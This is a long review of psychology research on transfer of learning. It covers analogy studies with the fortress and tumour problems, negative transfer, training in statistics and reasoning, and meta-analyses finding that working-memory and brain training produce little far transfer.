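Comparing the stories probably helps because it makes people do the abstracting themselves. To explain what the general and the fire chief have in common, you have to leave out the mines and the buckets, and what remains is close to the schema. With only one story, you can't easily tell which details are essential. You may understand the stated principle but remember it as the moral of a story about a war.

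People's written comparisons support this explanation. Among those who described the shared solution well, 91 per cent solved the tumour problem before getting a hint, compared with 30 per cent of those who described it poorly. However, better problem solvers may also write better descriptions, so ability could explain part of the difference.

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested the effect of comparison more directly. They gave 38 students both stories and asked half of them to describe the similarities. Before any hint, 47 per cent of the students who compared the stories solved the tumour problem, against 16 per cent of those who didn't. After a hint, the totals were 68 and 74 per cent respectively. Reading the two stories was therefore enough for most students to use the solution after a hint, but they were much more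 likely to think of it without one if they had compared the stories.

Stating the principle did help people who read two stories. In another of the 1983 experiments, with 143 students, about 62 per cent solved the tumour problem unprompted when each story ended with the principle, compared with 40 per cent when neither did. Perhaps the principle helped them put into words a similarity they could already see.

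Gentner and colleagues found that comparing two current examples also helps people recall an older experience with the same structure. Someone stuck on an unfamiliar problem might therefore benefit from finding a similar one and working out what the two have in common.

### Delay and a change of setting

In the early experiments, the same experimenter gave people the stories and, minutes later in the same room, the tumour problem. Spencer and Weisberg changed this in *Context-Dependent Effects on Analogical Transfer* (1986). Some students read two stories for an experimenter, and their class instructor then presented the tumour problem as a demonstration, either immediately or six minutes later. Very few solved it without a hint, even among those who had described the similarity between the stories well.

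Catrambone and Holyoak found much the same. Their students read two stories, then spent about half an hour on a questionnaire for a different experiment. Some tried the tumour problem straight afterwards and others a week later. In every group, between 6 and 11 per cent solved it before getting a hint, no more than you would expect from people who had read no story. Because students did almost as badly after half an hour as after a week, Catrambone and Holyoak concluded that the change of setting mattered more than the delay. Many students could still use the stories when told to, though fewer after a week (42 per cent) than after half an hour (65 per cent).

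Catrambone and Holyoak then made the conditions more favourable, one experiment at a time. They reworded the tumour problem to mention rays reaching the tumour "all at once", which hints at the simultaneous attack in the stories. They also replaced the open request for similarities with specific questions about goals, obstacles and methods. With the open request, students had often written about irrelevant themes such as a hero who saves the day. Finally, they added a third example, about an aquarium. The table shows the results for students who compared the stories.

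| Comparison task | Tumour problem | Gap | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stories, open request | Original wording | None | 47% | 68% |
| Two stories, open request | Original wording | A week | 7% | 47% |
| Two stories, open request | Reworded | A week | 23% | 62% |
| Two stories with detailed questions, then a third problem | Reworded | None or half an hour | 53% | 82% |
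| Three examples, detailed questions | Reworded | A week | 74% | 91% |

By the last experiment, nearly three-quarters of the students transferred the solution a week later, after an unrelated task and without a hint. It made no reliable difference whether they had solved the aquarium problem themselves or read it as a story with the answer.

That experiment had only 23 students, and its design can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the third example. The questions were also very leading. One asked why it was important that the soldiers arrived at the same time, and another asked the same about the water, which is almost the answer to the tumour problem. A teacher can write questions like these only after deciding which feature students will need later, and a mentor would have to guess that feature for a research problem that nobody has yet formulated.

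### Transfer without noticing

All these experiments depend on people recalling a story or a schema and knowing that they are using it. Day and Goldstone, in *Analogical Transfer from a Simulated Physical System* (2011), found transfer that doesn't seem to require this. Participants first worked with a simulation of a ball swinging between elastic bands, using a fan to control its motion. They then had to control a city's population, which rose and fell with similar dynamics. People did better at the second task when it called for the same strategy as the first. Most didn't report noticing any connection, and watching the ball worked as well as controlling it.

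This success is surprising because the second task looked nothing like the first. Day and Goldstone argue that transfer depends on how similar the two situations are in a person's mind rather than how similar they look. Someone who had watched the ball might picture the population swinging in the same way. If so, questionnaires about whether people thought of an earlier lesson will miss some transfer. But the second task followed soon after the first, so the result doesn't show whether this kind of transfer would still occur after the delays and changes of setting that stopped people from applying the fortress story.

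### Detterman's objection

Douglas Detterman, a psychologist who studies intelligence, thought that the field had greatly overstated its successes. *The Case for the Prosecution* (1993) defines transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation, and argues that significant transfer is rare and explains very little of what people do. Most studies had failed to find it. Where researchers reported success, they had often told participants that the earlier material would help, or had made the connection obvious. On this view, the 92 per cent of students who solved the tumour problem with a hint were following an instruction. Detterman advised teachers to teach people what they need to know, instead of teaching them something else and hoping that they will work out the rest.

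The objection to hints doesn't apply to results measured before students got a hint. Students applied the tumour solution to the lightbulb problem several days after a class, and 74 per cent of Catrambone and Holyoak's last group used the fortress solution after a week. Detterman could reply that the lasers in the lightbulb problem are a lot like the X-rays in the tumour problem, and that the comparison questions nearly gave the answer away. Both points are fair, but they're about how much help people need, and the students still applied a solution to a new problem without being told to.

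In Barnett and Ceci's nine-dimension framework, a hint makes transfer easier by reducing the demand on memory, but the transfer still has value. Only a student who already knows the fortress story can use it when someone mentions it. Among colleagues, one person's reminder can make up for another's failure to recall a lesson. Some of Detterman's critics thought that psychologists should measure how quickly people learn something new, rather than whether they can solve a new problem immediately and alone.

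Detterman's case is strongest for conditions that resemble ordinary life. People who had read two stories and then met a dissimilar problem in a new setting, without a reminder, did about as well as people who had read nothing. His case is weaker as a claim about what is possible, because comparing the stories carefully and wording the problem better raised the success rate about tenfold.

### When the wrong lesson comes to mind

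Retrieving the wrong lesson can be worse than retrieving none, because a person who retrieves nothing still has to think about the problem afresh. In one version of the fortress story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The matching solution is to cut a path to the tumour, although the problem states that operating is impossible. Among Gick and Holyoak's participants, 8 of the 10 who read this version proposed an operation of this kind, compared with 43 per cent of the others.

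Even a helpful story narrowed people's thinking. Students in Gick and Holyoak's booklet experiment proposed an average of 2.1 other solutions if they had no story and 1.2 if they had read about the fortress. Only 2 per cent of the fortress group suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28 per cent of the group with no story. Some students in the fortress group may have stopped because they had a good answer.

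The surface features that make a useful lesson hard to find can also bring a misleading one to mind. Holyoak and Koh cite a 1981 study in which Thomas Gilovich asked people how to resolve imaginary political crises. Incidental resemblances to real historical events influenced their recommendations. For example, the refugees in a crisis might flee in boxcars, as in the Second World War, or in small boats, as after the Vietnam War, though the means of transport has no bearing on whether to intervene.

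Repeated success can have the same effect within a single session. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water using three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, you can get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. The same method solved several more practice problems.

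Luchins then set a problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. In experiments of this kind, about three-quarters of adults who had done the practice problems used the long method, while people without the practice almost always used the short one. Another problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The practised method fails here because it gives 42, but 28 − 3 works. More than half of the practised people failed to solve it, while nearly everyone without the practice solved it. This is an example of negative transfer, because a few minutes of successful practice made people worse at a simple subtraction problem.

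Luchins found that telling people not to be blind reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The long method works on the first of these test problems, so some people may have seen no reason to look for another, but they did have a reason on the problem where it fails.

Years of knowledge can interfere in a similar way. In *Expertise as Mental Set* (1998), Jennifer Wiley gave people sets of three words and asked for a fourth that forms a common phrase with each. For "plate, broken, shot", the answer is "glass". People who know baseball tend to think of "home" first, because of home plate. "Home" also fits "broken", but not "shot". Across three experiments, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on misleading sets like this one than people who knew little, because their knowledge led them to search a part of memory that didn't contain the answer.

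In Wiley's task, the misleading cue came from knowledge of baseball, which was never supposed to help. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied experts working in their own field. They showed strong chess players a position with a well-known five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one, and asked for the shortest win. Many found the familiar mate and missed the faster one. In *Inflexibility of Experts – Reality or Myth?* (2008), they estimated that the familiar solution lowered players' performance to the level of people three standard deviations less skilled. The strongest players were the least affected.

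In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded the eye movements of expert chess players who had already found a familiar checkmate. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they had. A researcher who sincerely reports having looked for other explanations may likewise have kept focusing on evidence relevant to the first, so it would be safer to ask a colleague who hasn't heard that explanation to look for others.

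## Teaching general rules and principles

Charles Judd challenged Thorndike's theory. He thought that people form a generalisation from experience and can apply it wherever it holds, even to a task that looks unlike the one they practised. Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments couldn't rule this out, because they gave people few principles to learn.

### The underwater target

In an experiment Judd described in 1908, fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw small darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Water bends light, so the target isn't where it appears to be. Only one of the two groups of boys had heard a full explanation of refraction. At first the groups did about equally well, since everyone had to learn to throw the dart. Then the experimenters reduced the water to four inches. The boys without the theory made large and persistent errors, while the others adjusted quickly.

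The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes Judd's experiment as one of the most famous early studies of learning with understanding. But Judd published no scores and didn't say how many boys took part or what the instructor told them.

Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried a similar experiment in 1941. They had 90 eighth-grade boys shoot an air gun at an underwater target, because darts bounced off the water and were hard to aim. The target lay under six inches of water, and later under two. Thirty boys got no explanation, thirty read a short account of refraction with a diagram, and thirty read the same account plus a sentence on how deeper water puts an object farther from where it appears to be. Each boy kept shooting until he hit the centre, or the ring next to it, three times in a row. The table shows the average number of shots it took to reach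 the first of those three hits.

| Explanation | Target at six inches | Target at two inches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
| Refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Refraction and the effect of depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

At two inches, the best-informed boys needed 1.4 fewer shots than the uninformed ones, an effect size of about 0.6. The other differences were small enough to be due to chance. Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that theory helps transfer, as Judd had said. However, the best-informed boys were already 1.37 shots ahead at the first depth, and all three groups improved by about three shots when the depth changed, whereas in Judd's account the change had made the uninformed boys do worse. The explanation seems to have helped boys hit an underwater target at any depth more than it helped them adapt to a change in depth. The extra sentence also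 told the best-informed boys about the effect of depth, which the experimenters were going to change.

Judd and Thorndike disagreed less about principles than this history suggests. In 1903 Thorndike had included "ideas of method and general principles" among the most important elements that tasks can share. On his theory, refraction could be an element common to both depths. The remaining practical question is which kinds of principles people can learn in one setting and use in another.

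### A short lesson on sample size

According to the law of large numbers, the larger a random sample is, the more closely it tends to resemble the population it came from. People could use this principle almost every day. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether a lesson of about 25 minutes would change how people reason about ordinary events.

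They randomly assigned groups of adults and high school students, 347 people in total, to five conditions. People in the first condition read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn. Those in the second worked through three everyday problems with model answers, and those in the third did both. Those in the fourth received only a one-sentence definition and a brief example, and those in the fifth received nothing.

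Everyone then wrote answers to 18 problems. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a few minutes and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. In another, a student must choose between two colleges using either a short visit or the experience of friends. Coders who didn't know which training a person had received judged whether each answer used a statistical idea and, if so, whether it used the idea well.

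Without training, people gave statistical answers to 42 per cent of the problems where the law applied. The definition alone made no reliable difference (44 per cent). Either kind of training raised the figure to about 55 per cent, and both together raised it to 64 per cent. The share of statistical answers that were good also rose, from 54 to 71 per cent. The full training had an effect size of roughly 0.5 to 0.65 on the use of statistical ideas, depending on whether you allow for differences in problem difficulty. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a review posted on an online forum, gives a figure of about 0.55.

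The example answers were all about things that can be measured objectively, such as sports results, but they helped just as much with problems about personal impressions and obvious games of chance. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples and again found that the training helped no more with problems on the subject students had studied than with other problems.

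People who learn a new rule can also apply it where it doesn't fit. To check for this, the experimenters included seven problems in which the sample was large enough and any fault lay elsewhere. On three of these, about 16 per cent of trained people wrongly said the sample was too small, compared with 10 per cent of untrained people. On the other four, training made little or no difference. This negative transfer was modest, given that the lesson taught people to distrust small samples.

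People took the test right after the lesson, and the test booklet told those who had been trained that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. The reminder alone can't explain the results, because people who got only the definition did no better than people who got nothing. But the reminder may have been necessary, as it was for most readers of the fortress story.

Another experiment removed the reminder. Fong and colleagues randomly assigned male students in an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan to be telephoned in either the first or the last week of term. The caller said she was conducting a survey of opinions about sport. She asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. The statistical answer is that an exceptional season is partly luck, which is unlikely to repeat itself. Of the students called in the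 first week, 16 per cent gave an answer of this kind, compared with 37 per cent in the last week. She also asked why the leading batting averages are so high two weeks into a season, and the share of statistical answers rose from 50 per cent in the first week to 70 per cent in the last.

These are effects of about 0.6 and 0.5, and none of the 193 students suspected that the survey had anything to do with their course. This is better evidence of far transfer than the laboratory result, because the setting, the purpose and the social situation had all changed. But the evidence is mixed. The course made no difference to students' answers to two other questions, about tie-breakers in squash and whether marriage harms athletes' performance, and the experimenters couldn't explain why. They also had no comparison group of students who had spent the term on something else.

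### What a delay removes

In *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*, Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught students the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing, then tested them on one of the two subjects, immediately or two weeks later. On the immediate test, it made no difference which subject the examples had come from. Students tested after two weeks did just as well on the subject they had trained on but worse on the other, though still better than untrained students.

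Students' use of the rule appeared completely independent of its examples on the first day but depended partly on them two weeks later, so testing only on the first day would have been misleading. Memory for the details of the examples didn't account for what students retained, so they had probably kept some version of the rule itself. They may have become less likely to notice that it applied to the other subject.

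Even when the benefit of training lasts, other people may catch up. In the 1930s M. C. Barlow gave seventh- and eighth-grade pupils two weeks of lessons in analysing, abstracting and generalising. They then scored 5.35 points on a reasoning test, compared with 3.13 for pupils who had not taken the lessons. A year later, Barlow retested about 25 pupils from each group. The trained pupils averaged 5.72 and the untrained ones 5.81. The lessons seem to have taught something that the other pupils learned anyway within a year. The retested pupils may not have been typical, since those who missed the retest had different scores to begin with.

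### Two years of graduate school

Graduate students get years of practice applying the rules of their field, which a short lesson can't provide. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) tested students at the University of Michigan at the start of graduate study in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and tested 206 of them again two years later. It also compared separate groups of first- and third-year students.

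The test covered several kinds of reasoning. Statistical questions were like the one about batting averages. Methodological questions were about comparisons that could mislead. In one, a mayor credits an unpopular police chief with a 12 per cent fall in crime, and the student has to choose the evidence that would most weaken the claim. The best choice is that crime fell by 18 per cent in the two most similar cities nearby. Conditional questions were about rules of the form "if this, then that". In one, a health official must check that everyone entering a country has been vaccinated against cholera. The official needs to look only at the forms of people who are entering and people who are unvaccinated.

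Psychology students improved greatly on the statistical and methodological questions, and medical students improved substantially. Law and chemistry students showed no reliable change. On conditional questions, students in law, medicine and psychology improved over the two years, but chemistry students did not. All four groups made small gains in verbal reasoning.

Lehman and colleagues attribute this to what each field teaches. Psychologists learn about control groups and about people who select themselves into a study. Medical students learn that tests give false positives, and that smokers also tend to drink coffee. Lawyers practise reasoning about permissions and obligations. Chemists in their first years mostly study causes that always produce the same effect, so they have little use for these rules.

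The article concludes that a version of the doctrine of formal discipline is correct, though a very different one from the version schools used to justify teaching Latin. Studying chemistry did not help, as it should have if hard study strengthened the mind in general. The students improved at the kinds of reasoning that their courses gave them reason to practise, a result Thorndike could have accepted.

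These students were not randomly assigned to their fields. People who choose psychology may be more ready to learn statistics, or may learn it from the people around them. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The retested students in the four fields had begun with similar scores on everything except verbal reasoning, and other students who took the test twice within six weeks did no better the second time. But only 18 of the original 31 chemists took the second test, because the other 13 had left the programme.

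A partial replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared first- and third-year students in psychology and chemistry. The psychology students showed smaller gains than those at Michigan. The researchers then found gains only in the social-science branches of psychology, such as social and clinical. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, adjusted for admission test scores.

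| Students | Number in first and third year | Statistical and methodological questions | Conditional questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-science psychology | 17 and 15 | 40.5 → 64.2 | 32.7 → 51.6 |
| Natural-science psychology | 8 and 9 | 47.4 → 36.1 | 53.3 → 36.1 |
| Chemistry | 31 and 25 | 29.0 → 33.8 | 39.3 → 31.3 |

The split makes sense, because social psychologists study everyday behaviour and get used to asking what else could explain it. But the researchers made it after seeing that the overall effect was small, and the groups are tiny. The result also suggests another reading of the Michigan study. Social science students learn which alternative explanations are common in their field, and many of the test questions were about people and institutions. The students may have learned about their subject as well as a general rule about confounded comparisons, and a test about chemistry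 might have favoured the chemists.

In studies of other subjects, it is also hard to separate the effect of studying a subject from differences in who chooses it. *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers* reviews the evidence for philosophy and finds that much of it doesn't separate the two. The high test scores of philosophy students are especially weak evidence. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* addresses the problem with records of more than half a million American undergraduates. Students who were already more curious and strong in verbal reasoning were more likely to choose philosophy. Philosophy students still did better after the analysis adjusted for these differences, though it could adjust only for differences that had been measured.

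### Rules for experiments, forecasts and decisions

Training in experimental design comes closer to what researchers do. If you change two things at once and the result changes, you can't tell which of them was responsible. In *All Other Things Being Equal* (1999), Zhe Chen and David Klahr tested ways of teaching this to 87 children aged seven to ten. The children designed comparisons to find out, for instance, what makes a ball roll farther down a ramp. Chen and Klahr taught some of the children, with examples of good and bad comparisons, why a fair test changes only one thing. These children designed fair tests on about a third of trials before the lesson and nearly two-thirds afterwards, and they kept this up when they moved from one kind of apparatus to another, such as from ramps to springs. Children who answered probing questions about their designs but got no explanation didn't improve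 reliably.

Seven months later, Chen and Klahr gave third- and fourth-graders a written test on unfamiliar subjects. Only the trained fourth-graders did better than untrained classmates. A 2016 meta-analysis by Martin Schwichow and colleagues combined 72 studies of teaching this strategy and found a solid average effect of *g* = 0.61. But pupils taking these tests are told to design or judge an experiment, which prompts them to think about fair comparisons. Without that prompt, an alignment researcher comparing two models trained on different data may find it harder to notice that the models also differ in size, particularly if the result is the one they hoped for.

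People can also learn a general procedure for finding faults. According to the National Research Council, Klahr and Sharon Carver taught a four-step debugging procedure to children who were learning the programming language LOGO. The steps were to identify what is going wrong, represent how the program works, locate the fault, and correct it. They told the children that the same steps would help them correct written directions. The children's share of correct directions rose from 33 to 55 per cent. Earlier studies had often found no benefit from learning LOGO, but many hadn't checked whether the children had learned it.

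Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) tested training in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Volunteers estimated the probability of political events, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a course in probability that took about an hour. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters were more accurate. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) examined four years of the tournament and found that training improved Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, by 6 to 11 per cent. The benefits lasted for months of forecasting.

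The training transferred far in time but not in subject, because the course was written for the kind of question the forecasters went on to answer. *Transfer Learning in Humans* found no study of whether forecasting skill carries over between subjects. It quotes Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournament, and Dan Gardner as warning that learning to judge your chances at bridge won't make you a better political forecaster.

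Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge tested transfer to a task less like the training in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave 290 graduate students one training session against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. The students also worked on a business case about whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and its data look reassuring unless you ask for what is missing. Nobody told the students that the case was connected to the training. Students who trained before working on the case, some of them weeks earlier, were less likely to choose to race than those who trained afterwards.

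In this study, people transferred a rule to a realistic decision without a reminder. However, whether students did the training or the case first depended on their timetables rather than strict random assignment. The outcome was one choice in one case, which had a hidden flaw of exactly the kind the training covered.

Laboratory experimenters can also hide the purpose of training. Truong (2022) did this with the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Agnoli and Krantz (1989) had found that a short lesson with overlapping circles reduced the error, and Truong found that such training still worked when its purpose was disguised. This answers the objection that people were only doing what the experimenter plainly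 wanted. However, the test problems were close to the ones in the lesson.

### Which rules travel

The evidence for teaching statistics is much better than for teaching the principle behind the fortress story. One likely reason is that people already partly know the law of large numbers. Lehman and colleagues think the easiest rules to teach are those people have partly worked out from daily life. Training then improves these rules and extends their use. Fong and colleagues chose problems that some untrained people already answered statistically, and warn that a short lesson may not help with problems that almost nobody approaches this way.

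A comparison with logic supports this explanation. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and you must choose which to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but few people find it. The puzzle has the same logical form as the cholera problem. Lehman and colleagues report earlier experiments in which neither an intensive lesson on conditional rules nor a course in logic improved performance on problems of this form, while brief instruction about obligations did. The rules of logic cover more cases than the rules of obligation, but people already reason about who is allowed to do what, and can recognise when they are doing it.

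Recognising when a statistical rule applies matters at least as much as understanding the rule. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) argue in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that people reason statistically when it is clear what the sample is, when chance plainly plays a part, or when their culture treats the event as a matter of chance. Fong and colleagues asked why a traveller who has an excellent first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed on returning. Among students who had never taken statistics, 5 per cent gave a statistical answer, but 50 per cent gave one when told that the traveller had picked the dish by dropping a pencil on a menu in a foreign language. This cue made people think of chance, but it didn't improve the quality of their statistical answers, which depended on how much statistics they had studied. About 80 per cent of the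 scientists with doctorates gave a statistical answer even without the cue.

A rule can also be so general that it gives little help. The mathematician George Pólya compiled questions for people stuck on a problem, which *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes as strategies meant for any kind of mathematical problem. One of them, "Do you know a related problem?", is nearly always appropriate, but to answer it you still have to think of a related problem. "Did anything else differ between these two runs?" applies to fewer situations, but an alignment trainee can tell to ask it when there are two runs to compare, and can answer it by reading their settings.

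## Attempts to strengthen general mental ability

Some psychologists have tried to improve an ability that people use on almost every problem, rather than teach a rule that helps only with the problems it fits. Their usual target is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while working on it, as you do when adding two prices in your head. They propose that practice enlarges working memory, and that people then get better at everything that depends on it, including subjects they have never studied. People would then benefit without having to notice that an old lesson applies to a new problem, which many readers of the fortress story failed to do.

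Working memory training is a modern version of formal discipline that uses a computer task instead of Latin declensions and targets working memory rather than the old faculty of memory. People with a large working memory do tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier learning. According to Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, the two share about half their variation. But training could improve only the part of working memory that is unrelated to fluid intelligence. It could also raise scores on the practised task without enlarging working memory, much as you can memorise an eye chart without seeing any better.

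### The dual n-back experiments

In the dual n-back task, a person hears a letter and sees a square somewhere on a screen every three seconds, and indicates whether the letter or the square's position matches the one from *n* steps earlier. If *n* is 2 and the letters are K, P, K, the second K is a match. The program raises *n* after a good round and lowers it after a bad one, so the task stays difficult.

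Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, had people practise a working-memory task for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. On a test that involved completing abstract patterns, trained people improved more than untrained people, and those who had trained longest improved most. The researchers concluded that training can raise fluid intelligence and that more training raises it further. Several companies added the task to their brain-training programs.

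Redick and colleagues found problems with this evidence. The published result combined four small experiments, some with as few as seven people in a group. People who trained for 8 days took a different intelligence test from the rest. Those who trained for 19 days had twice as long for the test as those who trained for 12 or 17 days, so the experiments differed in more than the amount of practice. Only two of the four showed transfer to intelligence, and the comparison groups did no training of any kind.

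Redick and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 73 young adults. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back, and an active control group did 20 of an equally demanding visual search task, looking for a letter F among similar shapes. A third group did no training between tests. The researchers chose visual search because earlier work had found it unrelated to working memory.

Both training groups improved at what they practised, and 22 of the 24 people in the dual n-back group reached a higher *n* in their last session than in their first. But on 17 tests of intelligence, multitasking, working memory, knowledge and speed, neither group gained more than the people who had not trained. Three of the tests were so short that many people nearly got full marks before training. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but it was large enough to detect one of the size that earlier studies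 had reported.

Many participants believed the training had worked. Ten of the 23 dual n-back trainees who answered said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of the 49 other participants. One reported focusing better in class. An alignment programme that asks participants whether its exercises have sharpened their thinking could get equally encouraging answers even if nothing has changed.

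Other replications also failed. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports that trained people kept their skill at dual n-back for at least six months but did no better on anything else. *Is Working Memory Training Effective?* (Rode, Robson and colleagues, 2014) tested a similar idea with 282 third-graders, about half of whom did working-memory training at school. Children who did well on the training task also tended to do well on tests of school achievement, so the task seemed to draw on relevant abilities. Yet practising it produced only very small and inconsistent gains on those tests.

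In *Training Working Memory for Two Years* (2022), Luc Watrin, Gizem Hülür and Oliver Wilhelm tested whether training can change a basic capacity if it lasts much longer than a few weeks. They had 112 pupils, who started in ninth grade, practise various working-memory tasks for two years, and compared them with 113 pupils who took only the tests before and after. The trained pupils became much better at the practised tasks, but showed no transfer to fluid intelligence or general knowledge. A passive comparison group like this would normally favour the training.

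### Chess and music

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who don't play, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017). This could mean that chess makes people cleverer, or that clever people are more likely to take it up and stick with it. To find out which, Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments in which children studied chess or music, or trained their working memory, and then took tests of other abilities or school subjects.

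The average effects were 0.34 for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training, but they were smaller in comparisons with active control groups. The effect of music was 0.25 when the comparison group was children who did nothing special and 0.03 when it was an active control group. For working-memory training, the effects were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10.

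In a later and much larger test of chess, John Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned 100 English primary schools either to give a year group 30 hours of chess lessons or to carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, pupils at the chess schools did no better in mathematics than pupils at the other schools.

### How the estimate falls to zero

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of many such meta-analyses, a method called second-order meta-analysis. The data covered 21,968 participants and included video games and "exergames", which mix mental tasks with physical exercise.

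They began by averaging the effect sizes from individual experiments, giving more weight to the precise ones, which are mostly the large ones.

Next, they repeated the calculation using only experiments with active control groups, whose activity had to be engaging and mentally demanding. Watching videos or filling in questionnaires didn't count, but for exergames they accepted exercise without the mental tasks. The choice of control activity can affect the results. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, describe a laboratory in Padua that has reported medium to large benefits from one kind of memory training in older adults, often by comparing them with people who filled in questionnaires about their lives. When other researchers compared the same training with a demanding visual search task, they found a small near-transfer effect and no far transfer.

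Sala and colleagues also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of researchers to leave the others in a drawer. A small experiment gives a noisy estimate, and it has to find a large effect by luck or otherwise before the result is statistically significant. If mostly significant results get published, small experiments will report larger effects than big ones do. You can therefore plot each experiment's effect against its standard error (SE), a measure of how noisy the estimate is, and draw the line that fits best:

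Effect = *a* + *b* × SE

The value of *a* is where the line meets zero, and it estimates what a study with no noise would find. This is the precision-effect test, or PET. It tends to correct too much when the training really works, so if PET finds evidence of a real effect, researchers switch to a gentler version called PEESE, which uses the square of the standard error:

Effect = *a* + *b* × SE²

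Suppose three experiments have standard errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and find effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their weighted average is about 0.13. PET fits a straight line through the three points and estimates an effect of zero, because that is where the line falls when the standard error is zero. PEESE gives about 0.08. Neither method identifies why small experiments find larger effects. Publication bias may be the reason, but researchers might also supervise participants more closely in small experiments.

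Sometimes these methods give implausible answers. For action video games, the average effect was 0.08, but PET put it at −0.42, which would mean that playing the games seriously impairs mental ability. In such cases, Sala and colleagues used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary experiments where small ones with disappointing results appear to be missing, then recalculates the average. One version added 11 experiments and gave an estimate of −0.01.

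The table shows the overall averages.

| Outcome | All experiments | All, corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer from working-memory training | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Far transfer from all the programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

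The researchers had some freedom in choosing a correction. When PET gave no good evidence of a benefit, they generally used the estimate closest to zero, which favours their conclusion. But the choice makes little difference here, because far transfer is only 0.04 with active controls and no correction. An effect that small would move an average person past fewer than two people in a hundred.

They also asked whether some programmes work better than others. For far transfer, chance alone would make the ten averages differ, with a variance of about 0.0024. The actual variance was 0.0013, so there was no sign of real differences between programmes or age groups. For near transfer, the averages varied about four times as much as expected by chance, and children gained more than adults.

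Even the near transfer may not be a gain in capacity. Redick and colleagues asked people how they did the dual n-back task, and the one person who reached an *n* of 10 had grouped items into threes and pictured each letter inside its square. People who did less well reported similar tricks. Someone who learns to group letters might do better on another test with letters, but the trick won't help them complete a pattern.

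### Objections to the average

Other researchers dispute parts of this analysis. Jacky Au and colleagues (2020) compared experiments with active and passive control groups and found no meaningful difference between them. If they are right, far transfer must shrink in the experiments with active controls for some other reason, perhaps because these experiments are more careful in other ways. Gobet and Sala reply that Au and colleagues counted some experiments more than once and mixed near transfer with far. They think placebo effects matter mainly for far transfer, and found none in video-game training.

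Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the music data in *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* (2022) and concluded that music lessons do bring a small benefit. The figures from 2019 do not rule out a small benefit. The 18 comparisons with active control groups averaged 0.03, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.10 to 0.15. Results also varied more among the music experiments than among most of the others. Part of any benefit might be near transfer, because music lessons train careful listening and some of the tests asked children to pick out the sounds in words.

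Another objection is that averages hide how training works. A group of 48 researchers led by C. Shawn Green (2019) argue that every programme is different, so a single verdict on "brain training" is not very useful. Claudia von Bastian and colleagues (2022) recommend studying what changes in people who train, especially whether they gain capacity or learn to use their existing capacity more efficiently. Gobet and Sala answer that researchers should first check whether there is any real variation to explain. They add that if training helped some people and harmed nobody, the average would be above zero.

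That last argument is sound, but it can't rule out a small group who benefit. If one person in ten gained 0.3 and the others gained nothing, the average would be 0.03. Sala and colleagues found that same average when they pooled all 134 far-transfer comparisons with active controls. A slight remaining bias would also produce it, and nobody has found a reliable way to identify any people who benefit.

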